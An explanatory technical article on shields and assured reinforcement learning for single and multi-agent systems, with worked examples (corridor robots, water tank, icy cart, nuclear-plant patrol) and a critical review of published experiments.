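# Assured reinforcement learning and run-time shields for multi-agent systems

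## Agents that learn by trial, and what a shield adds

In reinforcement learning, a shield is a component that blocks or replaces an agent's action when the action could lead to a violation of a safety specification, a formal statement of what must never happen. The shield sits outside the learning algorithm, and its designers usually compute it by formal verification, meaning exhaustive calculation over a model of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields into reinforcement learning, and *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) extended them to several agents that learn at the same time. In assured reinforcement learning, a closely related approach, a verification tool first checks an abstract plan, and the agent then learns only behaviour consistent with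 that plan.

### Learning by trial

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent receives the current state of its environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward. The agent's policy maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to raise the expected value of the return $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

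The agent doesn't know in advance what its actions do, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. In a computer game, a bad trial only means restarting, but a robot can damage itself or something else. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even after training, when the agent has stopped exploring and takes the best action it knows, there is no guarantee that it will never choose an unsafe one.

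ElSayed-Aly and colleagues give an example in which two robots, blue and orange, stand in a corridor of six cells, with blue in cell 3 and orange in cell 4. Each can move left, move right or stay. A robot earns 10 for reaching cell 1 or cell 6 and loses 1 for a collision. At the start, neither policy contains anything about collisions. Orange's estimates include the loss of 1 only after it tries "left" while blue stays and the two collide. One collision is rarely enough for orange to learn to avoid them, because blue is learning too, and as blue's behaviour changes, what orange has learnt about "left" becomes outdated.

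### Safety belongs to the pair

The standard model of this situation is the Markov game. It has a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, and transition probabilities $P(s, a, s')$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ under the joint action $a$, which is the combination of actions that all agents take in the same step. With three actions each, the two robots have nine joint actions. When blue stands directly to the left of orange, three of them end in a collision. With blue's action written first, these are (stay, left), (right, stay) and (right, left), the last of which is an attempt to swap places. The other six are safe.

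Each of the three is unsafe because of how the two robots' actions combine. Orange's "left", for example, is harmless if blue also moves left. If each robot had its own rule that allowed only actions that are safe whatever the other robot does, blue could only move left and orange could only move right. They would have to back away from each other, and neither could stand still, even though (stay, stay) is safe.

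*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a minimal example. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe. Separate rules allow each agent only 0. If the team's reward is highest at (1, 0), these rules block the best safe behaviour, which a shield that checks the pair of actions would allow.

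### Two formulas, read aloud

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for statements about sequences of states. Besides "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$) and "not" ($\neg$) it has operators for time, such as "always" ($\Box$), "next" and "until". Let $d$ be blue's cell number minus orange's, and let $C$ mean that the robots pick one of the three colliding pairs listed above. The corridor's safety specification, which ElSayed-Aly and colleagues spell out pair by pair, then shortens to this, where the dots stand for the mirror-image case with blue on the right:

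$$\Box\,\neg\big(d=0 \;\vee\; (d=-1 \wedge C) \;\vee\; \dots\big)$$

In plain words, the robots never share a cell, and they never pick one of the three colliding pairs while blue is directly to the left of orange.

A formula is a safety specification if every violation is evident after finitely many steps and nothing that happens later can repair it. "Both robots eventually reach the ends of the corridor" is not a safety specification, because after any finite delay the robots could still arrive. Two robots that never move satisfy the corridor's safety formula, so the incentive to move has to come from the reward.

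Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) adds numbers. El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León (2021), in *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors*, have three robots collect flags in a building watched by cameras, and one of their constraints is

$$P_{<0.15}(\Diamond\, captured_1)$$

The diamond means "eventually", so the probability that the cameras ever catch robot 1 must be below 0.15. Robots 2 and 3 have a looser limit of 0.3 because an operator may value some robots more than others.

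Adalat and colleagues count a policy as satisfying an LTL safety formula only if every run it can generate, however unlikely, satisfies the formula. The PCTL limit, by contrast, would still be met if the cameras caught robot 1 on 14 missions out of 100.

Often only the weaker promise is possible. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, a delivery drone cannot rule out a collision with aircraft that behave very irregularly. The time span then matters a lot. If the corridor floor is slippery and each step carries a 1% chance of a collision whatever the robots do, the chance of at least one collision is about 18% over 20 steps and above 99% over 500. Most probabilistic guarantees therefore hold for a fixed number of steps, called the horizon.

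A shield that enforces a risk limit step by step can also let the total risk exceed that limit. Könighofer and colleagues describe an agent that chooses at each step between a harmless action A and an action B that leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The specification allows a total risk of 0.1 within four steps, so the agent may take B once. A shield that accounts only for future risk will permit B at every step, since the agent could choose A from then on. An agent that takes B four times fails with probability $1 - 0.9^4$, about 0.34. A shield could instead track the risks already taken, but Könighofer and colleagues regard such schemes as conservative and hard to compute, and they accept that the total risk may exceed the limit. A shield threshold of 0.1 therefore does not guarantee that the system fails with probability at most 0.1, which needs a separate proof.

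### Model checking and abstraction

Model checking decides by exhaustive computation whether a model satisfies a formula. For the corridor formula it is enough to follow every joint action from every reachable state and look for a collision. For probabilities the computation works backwards from the bad states. Let $x_s^h$ be the smallest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from state $s$ within $h$ steps. It is 1 if $s$ is itself unsafe. For every other state it is 0 when $h = 0$, and otherwise

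$$x_s^h = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, x_{s'}^{h-1}$$

In each state the calculation takes the safest action and averages over what might happen next. In *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking*, Parker (2023) considers exhaustiveness the method's main strength, because it finds rare combinations of events that simulation might miss, or proves that there are none. He also calls scalability a perennial issue, and adding agents makes it worse. El Mqirmi and colleagues count about 15,000 states for the flag-collecting building with one robot and about 820 million with three.

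The usual remedy is abstraction, a smaller model that merges states of the real one and keeps what the safety specification needs. Two robots in six cells can occupy 36 pairs of positions, but the corridor formula depends only on the signed distance between them, which takes 11 values. The model can also leave out the reward, the battery level and the colour of the walls. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues give the example of a search-and-rescue team whose operators have only low-resolution satellite images of the terrain. These images may be enough to compute a shield but not to plan a route, which the robots still have to learn.

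The abstraction must include every dangerous thing the real environment can do. Suppose blue is in cell 1 of the corridor and orange is in cell 2, and both choose "left". A model that tracks distance but omits the end wall predicts that the gap stays at one cell. If the wall holds blue in place, orange drives into blue. A shield computed from that model would allow both moves, and the proof behind it would still be correct, because it is a proof about the model. More generally, Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield's guarantees are always relative to its model. They add that a shield can keep a system out of any state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies the objects around it correctly.

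### The shield in the loop

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent's action goes straight to the environment. A shield can intervene before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterwards, by checking the chosen action and replacing it if it is unsafe. For example, if the robots in the corridor pick (stay, left), the shield sends (stay, stay) to the environment instead and gives the orange robot a penalty of 1. The orange robot still learns that "left" was a bad choice, but without a collision.

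The shield has to check where actions lead as well as whether the formula forbids them at the current step. If one empty cell separates the robots, the formula forbids no pair of actions at that distance, but (right, left) brings both robots into the middle cell. The shield has to use its model to predict this. For heavier or faster machines, it must look much further ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before anything abnormal is visible. Their shield does this planning in advance by solving a game against a worst-case environment. It is also meant to interfere as little as possible, forbidding an action only if the action could endanger safety.

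### Penalties and budgets

Penalizing collisions, the obvious alternative to a shield, teaches a robot only through collisions that have already happened. The size of the penalty is also hard to choose. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, gives a one-variable problem in which no penalty weight produces the solution the designer wants. Each weight yields a solution that either breaks the constraint or satisfies it by more than necessary, which worsens the objective. The example is artificial and involves no robot, but ElSayed-Aly and colleagues saw something similar in their tests, where a high enough collision penalty made some agents stop pursuing their targets.

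The other common approach keeps safety out of the reward and gives it a budget. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list as one of the most popular formulations

$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^\pi \le \xi$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $V_r^\pi$ its expected total reward, $V_c^\pi$ its expected total safety cost and $\xi$ the budget. This is a constraint on an average. With a budget of 25, a policy that costs 10 in 36 episodes and 150 in the other four has an average cost of 24 and passes. The worry is not only arithmetical: *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) followed trained policies through 40 episodes per task, against a budget of 25, and in the costliest navigation episodes the violations piled up over substantial parts of the run. Much stricter formulations appear in the same survey by Wachi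 and colleagues, among them one that requires the cost to stay within its limit at every single step with probability 1. That one comes closest to what a shield with an absolute guarantee enforces.

Limiting the average cost is sometimes better than blocking every risky action, though. *ProSh* (2025) constructs a small problem with a cost limit of 0.5 in which the best permissible policy takes a risky action half the time. A classic shield would always block that action, so the agent could not follow the best policy. When the cost is energy or wear, the operator cares about the average and a shield is the wrong tool, but an average limit is hard to justify when the cost is two robots being in the same cell. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the two methods as complementary, with constrained training to make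 unsafe proposals rarer and a run-time check to stop those that remain.

### What to ask of a shield

Since the proof is about a model, it matters what each system's designers must know in advance. They may need all the transition probabilities, a coarse map, or only how to stop the machine. Systems also differ in whether their guarantees hold for every run or only with some probability, how many steps they cover, and whether they apply during training as well as afterwards.

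A shield requires computation, and it can either lower or raise an agent's performance. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone in gusty wind, using shields with a horizon of 20 steps and three different risk thresholds. The shield that tolerated no risk sent the drone the long way round a building, so its final reward was lower. The shields with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 let the drone fly between the buildings, and it learnt faster and received more reward than it did without a shield.

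## A single-agent shield built by solving a safety game

Alshiekh and colleagues build a shield from a safety specification and an abstraction of the environment. They turn both into automata and combine them into a game between the agent and a worst-case environment. They then compute the states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever. The shield allows only actions that are guaranteed to keep the game in those states.

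### From a specification to a game

The paper's running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve and must learn to save energy without knowing in advance how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The safety specification requires that the tank never runs dry or overflows. To limit wear, it also requires the valve to stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The abstraction contains only the flow rates, which are 0 to 1 litre per second out and 1 to 2 litres per second in while the valve is open.

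A safety automaton is a finite-state machine that follows a run and enters an error state as soon as the run violates the specification. For the valve rule, it must track the valve's position and how long ago the valve last moved. The abstraction is also an automaton, but it enters its error state when the tank does something the model rules out, such as losing 5 litres in one second.

Both automata run side by side in the game, so each game state pairs a state of one with a state of the other. In each round, the environment picks an observation and the agent then picks an action. The agent loses if the specification's automaton reaches its error state first. It wins if the abstraction's automaton reaches its own error state first, because the agent only has to handle environments that fit the abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all the losing states into one error state and all the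 states won this way into one "paradise state", which leaves 602 states in the tank's game.

This is a safety game, which the agent wins by staying in safe states whatever the environment does. Its winning region is the set of states from which the agent can do so forever. For the tank, solving the game gives two thresholds that are not in the specification. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres if nothing flows out. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because three seconds without inflow can drain 3 litres.

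### Solving a game by hand

A smaller problem shows how the computation works. A cart rolls along an icy track that ends at a drop. Its state consists of the number of free cells in front of it, from 0 to 6, and its speed, from 0 to 3. At each step the cart can lower its speed by one (brake), keep it (hold) or raise it by one (accelerate). It then moves forward a number of cells equal to its new speed. If it moves, the environment decides whether it slides one cell further on the ice. The cart falls if it moves more cells in total than were free.

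The computation starts with $W_0$, the set of all 28 states in which the cart has not fallen. Each round keeps the states in which at least one action is sure to lead back into the current set:

$$W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \exists a \text{ such that every possible result of } a \text{ in } s \text{ lies in } W_k \,\}$$

Round 1 removes the states in which every action might make the cart fall immediately. At speed 2, even braking leaves a speed of 1, which moves the cart one or two cells, so it needs two free cells. At speed 3, it needs three. Five states don't meet these conditions.

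Round 2 removes the state with speed 3 and four free cells. Braking from there leaves the cart at speed 2 with two free cells, or with only one if it slides, and round 1 already removed the state with speed 2 and one free cell. The speed-3 state is removed even though the cart would survive with luck. Round 2 also removes the state with speed 3 and three free cells.

Round 3 removes no states, so the computation has reached a fixed point. The remaining 21 states are the winning region. In the table, a number gives the round in which a state is removed, and W marks the states in the winning region.

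| Speed | 0 free cells | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | W | W | W | W | W | W | W |
| 1 | W | W | W | W | W | W | W |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | W | W | W | W | W |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | W | W |

The seven states with numbers are unrecoverable, meaning that the cart is still on the track but no choice of actions guarantees it will stay there. Every round except the last removes at least one state, so the computation always ends.

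The shield follows from the table. At speed 1 with five free cells, the cart may accelerate, because it will then be at speed 2 with two or three free cells, and both states are in the winning region. With four free cells, it may not accelerate, because a slide would leave it at speed 2 with one free cell. The cart wouldn't fall in that step, but it would fall in the next one if it slid again.

### Lists and corrections

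A preemptive shield acts before the agent chooses, by listing every action that is sure to lead back into the winning region. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes this list as the game's maximally permissive winning strategy, meaning that it includes every action a winning strategy could use. In effect, the agent learns in an environment where the unsafe actions don't exist.

A post-posed shield checks each action after the agent chooses it and replaces any that could lead out of the winning region. The agent needs no information about the shield, so this also works for a policy that has finished training.

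When the shield replaces an action during training, the learner updates its estimate for the replacement with the reward it actually received. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two options for the rejected action. The learner can record a punishment, as the orange robot did in the corridor, or the same reward as for the replacement. Under the second option, the cart learns that accelerating near the drop is as good as braking, because whenever it tried to accelerate there, the shield braked. That does no harm while the shield is on, but without it the cart would go over the edge. Punishments don't guarantee a safe final policy either, so the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

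The agent can also give the shield a ranking of actions instead of a single action. The shield then executes the highest-ranked safe action, and chooses an action itself only if every ranked action is unsafe. This gives the agent more say in which action is taken, and the agent can update its estimates for several actions in one step.

A learning algorithm that converges on Markov decision processes, the single-agent counterpart of Markov games, still converges with a shield, because the environment and the shield together form such a process. This argument requires the shield's rule for choosing replacement actions to stay the same throughout training. The learner must also be able to observe the shield's state, for example how long ago the valve moved, unless the latest observation determines everything the shield needs.

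### Correctness and minimal interference

The shield's correctness follows by induction. The run starts in the winning region. Whatever the environment does there, at least one action is sure to keep the run in the region, so the shield always has a safe action available and the run never leaves. The specification's automaton can therefore reach its error state only after the environment does something the abstraction excludes. If the starting state lies outside the winning region, no shield can give this guarantee for that specification and abstraction.

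Alshiekh and colleagues also prove minimal interference, which means that the shield interferes as little as possible. If the shield blocks an action, the environment could force a violation after that action using only moves that the abstraction allows. Consider an environment that makes every move the abstraction allows with some positive probability. It fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, and once the agent takes the action, a violation has positive probability no matter what the agent does later. The true environment might be this one, so a shield with an absolute guarantee must block the action.

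The shield is therefore minimal only relative to the abstraction. If the cart's track is dry, the cart never slides, and a speed of 3 with four free cells is harmless, but the shield will still prevent it. A more cautious abstraction restricts the cart more, but the guarantee still holds.

An abstraction that leaves out a dangerous behaviour is worse. Suppose the water tank springs a leak that the abstraction doesn't include, and loses 3 litres per second. Once the readings contradict the abstraction, the game enters the paradise state, where every action counts as winning, so the shield stops blocking anything. Engineers could at least have the system raise an alarm when it enters that state, since this proves that the abstraction is wrong.

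In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) note that designers seldom know the dynamics that matter for safety. They learn the transition probabilities from samples, keep a set of values consistent with the data, and build the shield for the worst values in that set. The guarantee therefore holds with high confidence rather than certainty. It also concerns the probability of satisfying an LTL formula, whereas the 2017 shield rules out violations altogether.

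### The experiments of 2017

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four simulated settings on a desktop computer. In a 9×9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured areas in a fixed order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The shield took 2 seconds to compute. The shield for a 15×9 grid with a moving opponent took 0.6 seconds. Only the unshielded robots received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. In the larger grid, the robot found the best route only when it submitted rankings of three actions and was not punished for the unsafe ones.

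In the second setting, a simulated car learnt to drive clockwise around a block. The shield again took 2 seconds to compute, and its only input was which side of the car, if any, was within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed and learnt faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of training.

The third was *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which the agent steers a submarine. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and kept it from surfacing without divers while it had enough oxygen. The game score was about the same with and without the shield, but the shielded agent broke neither rule. For the water tank, the shield took less than a second to compute. Agents with and without the shield found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

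These results show that a shield need not slow learning down, but the experiments did little to test the abstraction. The abstraction was exact in the grid worlds. In *Seaquest*, the agent saw only the screen, while the shield read its inputs directly from the simulator. A real submarine would have to measure its depth and oxygen, and the measurements could be wrong.

Tools have since automated some of this work. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a workflow for MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, in which software computes the shield from a generated model and a safety property. One test uses a shield that tolerates no risk in a world where an adversary can catch the agent. Because the shield handles evasion, the agent can focus on the task instead of learning to escape by trial and error.

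### The cost of calling a shield at every step

The 2017 shields are finite-state machines, so looking up a safe action takes little time. Robots with distance sensors receive continuous readings, which need more elaborate shields. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measured the run-time overhead of such a shield in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their main test was Particle World, in which an agent with four distance sensors moves towards a target while avoiding obstacles.

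The five best of more than 250 trained agents had no collisions in 100 random trials. However, a program that checks a neural network's output for every possible input found situations in which each of the five would collide. Adding a shield eliminated the collisions and changed only 5% to 11% of the actions, but episodes took 31 to 40 times as much computing time.

Corsi and colleagues therefore switch the shield off wherever they can prove that the agent doesn't need it. They split the space of possible inputs into regions and use sampling to estimate which regions are safe. Then they run the exhaustive check on the regions that seem safe and reclassify any that contain a dangerous input. About 60,000 small unsafe regions can remain, and checking the current input against them at every step would itself take time. So they merge the regions into fewer, larger ones, which may include some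 safe inputs. This adds a few unnecessary calls to the shield but leaves the guarantee intact.

The shield was then active for 29% to 45% of the steps, and the overhead fell to between 13 and 22 times the unshielded computing time. The exhaustive check took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per agent on a computing cluster. It applies to one fixed network, so it would have to be repeated after further training.

A factor of 13 is still large, but the agents' networks have only two hidden layers of 16 neurons each and take very little time to run, so the same shield would add proportionally less to a bigger network. In a second task, in which a simulated robot navigates without a map, the overhead fell from 4–5 times to 1.5–3.6 times. However, Corsi and colleagues skipped the exhaustive check there, so the regions without a shield have only a probabilistic guarantee. The robot's laser sensor can also miss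 an obstacle between two of its beams, and no shield that relies on the sensor can detect it.

### When the agent cannot see its state

So far, the cart can always observe how many free cells it has. Suppose instead that there is fog, and at speed 1 the cart can only narrow the number to four or five. Accelerating is safe with five but not with four, so the shield has to forbid it. In general, the shield must track the set of states the agent might be in, called the belief support, and allow only actions that are safe for the whole set. With $n$ states there are up to $2^n - 1$ such sets.

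In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) report how quickly computing a shield becomes unmanageable as the number of states grows. In one task, the agent moves through a maze with traps. Its moves vary in length, and it can see only whether it is standing on a trap, on the exit or on neither. Computing the shield took 6,314 seconds with 257 states, and with 401 states it hit the time limit of 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. In another task, where the agent can see its surroundings and has to escape a faster robot, the same method took 1,510 seconds with 10,368 states. The number of states the method can handle thus depends heavily on how much the agent can observe.

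Carr and colleagues address this by dividing the problem, for instance by cutting the maze into quadrants. Each quadrant gets its own shield and its own model, which includes the states just across its border as end points. If the agent might be in either of two quadrants, it may take only actions that both shields allow. They prove that if the parts together cover every state, no sequence of permitted actions leads to a forbidden state. For the maze with 401 states, the divided computation took 1,605 seconds.

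Carr and colleagues claim that their method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than other approaches do, but their table shows a smaller gain. The largest problem they solved in parts has at most about five times as many states as the largest one they solved whole, wherever the table lists both sizes. In one other case, the computation on the whole problem timed out before producing a state count, so the sizes can't be compared.

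The theorem is also weaker than the one from 2017 in that it doesn't show that a permitted action always remains. If the cart's track were cut in two, the model of the first half would treat crossing the border as an end point, whatever the cart's speed. The cart could then enter the second half too fast to stop, and that half's shield would have no safe action to permit. The experiments showed no sign of this problem. Agents without a shield averaged 3,153 violations during learning and 1,023 afterwards, while agents with either kind of shield had none. During learning, however, agents with divided shields completed only 75% of their runs, against 90% for agents with a single shield. After learning, both completed 95%.

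### Requirements about what must eventually happen

So far, only the reward has given the agent a reason to act, but some tasks also require that something good eventually happens. A warehouse robot, for example, must not drop a parcel and must eventually deliver it. Logicians call the second requirement liveness. A maximally permissive shield can't enforce liveness. Waiting one more step never makes delivery impossible, so the shield would always allow waiting, and the robot could wait forever without breaking a rule at any step.

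Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the STARs*, solve this by changing the probabilities with which a trained policy picks its actions. Their computation sorts the critical actions into groups. Unsafe actions get probability zero. Some actions are harmless only if the agent eventually stops taking them, and their probability falls with each use. Others must keep occurring if the agent keeps returning to the states where they are available. For each group of these, the shield counts the visits on which the agent had the opportunity and didn't use it. It adds to their probability

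$$\gamma \cdot n$$

where $n$ is the count and $\gamma$ is an adjustable enforcement parameter, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Suppose a robot at a junction turns towards the delivery point with probability 0.01 and otherwise drives on, and $\gamma$ is 0.1. After five missed turns, the probability of turning is $0.51/1.5$, or 0.34. After ten it is about 0.5. The shield also sets any probability at or below a small threshold to zero. With a threshold of 0.05, the robot is certain to turn after 188 missed opportunities.

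No single step makes intervention necessary here, so minimal interference needs a different definition. Anand and colleagues prove that, over any fixed number of steps, the shield lowers the probability of each course of events that can still satisfy the requirement by at most a chosen margin, provided $\gamma$ and the threshold are small enough. An operator can raise $\gamma$ when a goal becomes urgent, and can add new goals without retraining the policy.

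In 383 randomly generated grid worlds, a higher $\gamma$ made a robot visit the required area more often, but its average reward fell further below the optimum. The loss was steeper when the required area was far from the rewards. Anand and colleagues also computed shields for a cooperative cooking game with between 68,000 and 2.2 million states, which took about an hour. These games are far larger than the roughly 10,000 states that undivided shields can handle under partial observation, but here the shield has access to the exact state.

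The last test used a simulated lunar lander with a policy trained to land safely anywhere. Without a shield, it landed on the helipad in 10.5% of 200 runs. A shield that only kept it from leaving the area or landing elsewhere raised this to 31%, and the new shield raised it to 87%. Both shields rely on an abstraction, a 60×60 grid in which each use of a thruster moves the lander by one cell. The simulated lander has eight state variables, including velocity and tilt, and doesn't move this way, so the 87% is a measured success rate without a supporting proof.

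## Assured reinforcement learning: learning inside a verified abstract plan

In assured reinforcement learning, the agent works out the details of a plan that a model checker has already verified. The requirements can therefore apply to the whole mission, for example by limiting the total risk of damage, and can cover performance as well as safety. By contrast, the shield that Alshiekh and colleagues built checks actions one at a time and leaves the plan to the learner.

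George Mason and colleagues introduced the method in 2017 for a single agent. According to El Mqirmi and colleagues, Mason's group built the abstract model by hand and offered no proof that a property verified in the model also holds in the real environment. Two groups extended the method to multiple agents in 2021. Riley, Calinescu and colleagues at the University of York still built the model by hand in *Reinforcement Learning with Quantitative Verification for Assured Multi-Agent Policies*. El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León at Imperial College London automated the abstraction and supplied such a proof.

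### Planning a patrol

In the York example, two simulated robots patrol six rooms of a nuclear power plant and must visit each room at least three times. Their batteries must not drop below 35%. Room 4 is highly radioactive, and the total risk of damage there must not exceed 0.20.

The first stage is an abstract model in which each state combines a room with a count of the visits so far. The model leaves out travel times and exact paths, and assigns each move the battery use of the longest route. The risk of visiting room 4 depends on the hallways used to enter and leave. Using hallway A both ways takes 30 seconds and has a risk of 0.03, while using hallway D both ways takes 46 seconds and has a risk of 0.07. Entering through one and leaving through the other has a risk of 0.04.

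In the second stage, the designers write the requirements in PCTL, extended with expected costs, and the model checker PRISM searches for plans that keep both battery use and risk low. Three visits through hallway A add up to a risk of 0.09, which is acceptable, but three through hallway D add up to 0.21, which exceeds the limit. Adding the risks slightly overestimates the chance of damage. For three visits at 0.07 each, the chance of damage on at least one is $1 - 0.93^3$, or about 0.196, which would be just within the limit.

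PRISM may return several Pareto-optimal plans, meaning that none is better than another on one objective without being worse on the other. A person then chooses among them. Each plan is a list of moves, such as "robot 2 goes from room 2 to room 0". In the code that Riley and colleagues print, every move is certain to succeed, so at this stage PRISM is in effect solving a route-planning problem with two objectives.

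In the third stage, the designers remove every action that conflicts with the chosen plan, and the robots learn using the remaining actions. They use Q-learning, in which each robot keeps a table of estimated future rewards for every state and action. In the experiment, the plan made each robot solely responsible for two rooms and let the robots share the other two.

Without a plan, the robots needed more than 150 of the 200 training episodes before they consistently completed the patrol. Their final policy had the lowest possible risk, 0.09, but broke the battery limit. With the plan, they learnt to complete the patrol sooner and never exceeded the risk limit. They met the battery limit "from very early on", but not from the first episode. This delay matters because Riley and colleagues class both limits as safety requirements. Removing actions limits a robot's radiation exposure even if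 it moves at random, but a robot that hasn't yet learnt to move efficiently can still waste its battery within the plan.

### More robots, other learners and outdated plans

In his thesis, *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints*, Riley (2022) extended this work and tested the method on three more radiation maps, a building with surveillance cameras, and a search-and-rescue task. The constraints stay in place after learning.

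On the first map, two robots had to visit eight points, two of them irradiated, with a damage risk of at most 10%. Robots without a plan still broke this limit late in training, while the measured risk for robots with a plan stayed at about 7% through all 300 episodes. This result is hard to connect with the model in the thesis's appendix, which gives a risk of 0.1 for a move into or out of an irradiated point and 0.2 for a move between the two. Any route that visits each irradiated point exactly three times then has a total of 1.2, so the listed values can't be probabilities on the same scale as the 7%, and they don't distinguish one such route from another. The experiment shows that the constrained robots behaved consistently, but the printed model alone doesn't establish that they meet the 10% limit.

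The second map has six points, one of them irradiated, and a limit of 20%. Riley used it to compare three learning algorithms under the same method. Independent Q-learners ignore each other's actions, Team-Q learners choose joint actions, and a WoLF-PHC learner adjusts the probabilities of its actions depending on how well the learner is doing.

| Algorithm | Final battery, team total | Final risk | Last episode with an empty battery |
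| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent Q-learning | 64% | 15% | 130 |
| Team-Q | 51% | 10% | 60 |
| WoLF-PHC | 68% | 11% | 100 |

All three algorithms stayed below 20% throughout, so the risk limit didn't depend on which one the robots used. Batteries ran out during training, as expected from the nuclear patrol.

The third map had two light robots and a heavier one with better radiation shielding. The model checker found a plan that sent the heavy robot on short trips, almost all of them to irradiated points, and gave the long journeys to the light ones. This division of labour followed from differences in battery use and risk in the model, without anyone having programmed it.

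The camera task used neural networks instead of tables. Three agents had to collect at least six of nine flags while keeping the risk of detection below 30%. The verified plan allowed them to reach seven flags, and they eventually learnt to collect all seven. The risk varied a lot between episodes but never passed 30%.

In the search-and-rescue task, two robots have a plan for a damaged building when some passages open and others close. The designer then has to correct the model and verify a new plan, and the robots would normally have to relearn everything. Riley's first remedy is to compare the two plans and copy the learned values for the parts they share. With the copied values, the robots reliably collected all six flags after about 350 episodes, compared with 1,000 when they started afresh. This was a favourable case, because copying removed about half of the 264 states from the learning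 problem.

His second remedy lets the robots update the model themselves. When a robot notices a change, the team keeps to the unaffected areas while the model checker computes a new plan. The robots again learnt to collect all six flags without exceeding the risk limit, but took more than six times as long as with the first remedy. The second remedy also assumes that the robots can recognise every new danger. Until a robot notices a change, it follows a plan verified against an outdated model of the building.

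Riley's tasks all involve navigation and use at most three agents. He expects verifying a model with more agents to be demanding, and he reports that the available tools work poorly with more than two objectives at once. The model checker may also find no acceptable plan. Riley considers this result useful because, if the model is accurate, it means the team shouldn't be deployed.

### An abstract game with options

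The Imperial version uses the flag-collecting task, which Mason and colleagues had set for one robot. The robots must also reach a goal area, and cameras watch four of the building's passages. A robot can cross a watched passage directly, partly hidden or hidden. Between rooms C and E, for example, the camera catches it with probability 0.21, 0.14 or 0.07 respectively. El Mqirmi and colleagues use three robots and six flags, which gives about 820 million states, far too many to check directly.

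Assured reinforcement learning therefore checks an abstract Markov game, whose states are groups of real states and whose actions are options. An option consists of the states in which it may start, a policy to follow, and the states in which it ends. For example, "go from hall B to room C" is an option that may take dozens of real steps. The robots finish their options at different times, so the team chooses its next joint option only when all the robots have finished.

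For a joint option $\vec{o}$, the probability of moving from group $\bar{s}$ to group $\bar{s}'$ is

$$\bar{P}(\bar{s}, \vec{o}, \bar{s}') = \sum_{s:\, z(s) = \bar{s}} w_s \sum_{s':\, z(s') = \bar{s}'} P(s, \vec{o}, s')$$

where $z$ assigns each real state to its group and $w_s$ is the weight of state $s$ within the group. The formula averages over the states in which the robots might start. If a crossing were much riskier from one corner of the hall than from the rest, the average would hide this, so the states in a group need to offer the same prospects.

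### Why a verified property carries over

El Mqirmi and colleagues ensure this with a stutter bisimulation, a way of grouping states that meets two conditions. First, states in the same group must have the same labels, such as "robot 1 is in hall B" or "flag C is collected". Second, for any joint action available in one state, every other state in its group must have a joint option with the same probability of ending in each group. While the option runs, the team may pass only through states in the starting group and then states in the final group.

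"Stuttering" here means repeating labels. A real robot may spend twelve steps in hall B before it enters room C, while the abstract robot needs one move. If consecutive repeats of a label count as one, both produce the sequence "hall B, room C".

A program can compute the groups by first putting all states with identical labels together. If one state in a group has a transition that another cannot match, the program splits the group into the states that can match it and those that can't. It repeats this until no group needs splitting. For example, if part of a hall lies behind a one-way door, the states there have the same label as the rest of the hall, but a robot can no longer reach the same rooms from them, so the program gives them their own group.

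The drawback of this automation is that the algorithm needs the complete real game as input, including the transition probabilities. For the flag task, El Mqirmi and colleagues consider it enough to know the layout of the rooms and the range of the cameras' detection probabilities. In an unknown environment, someone would first have to obtain this information. The researchers leave a more efficient way of building the abstraction to future work.

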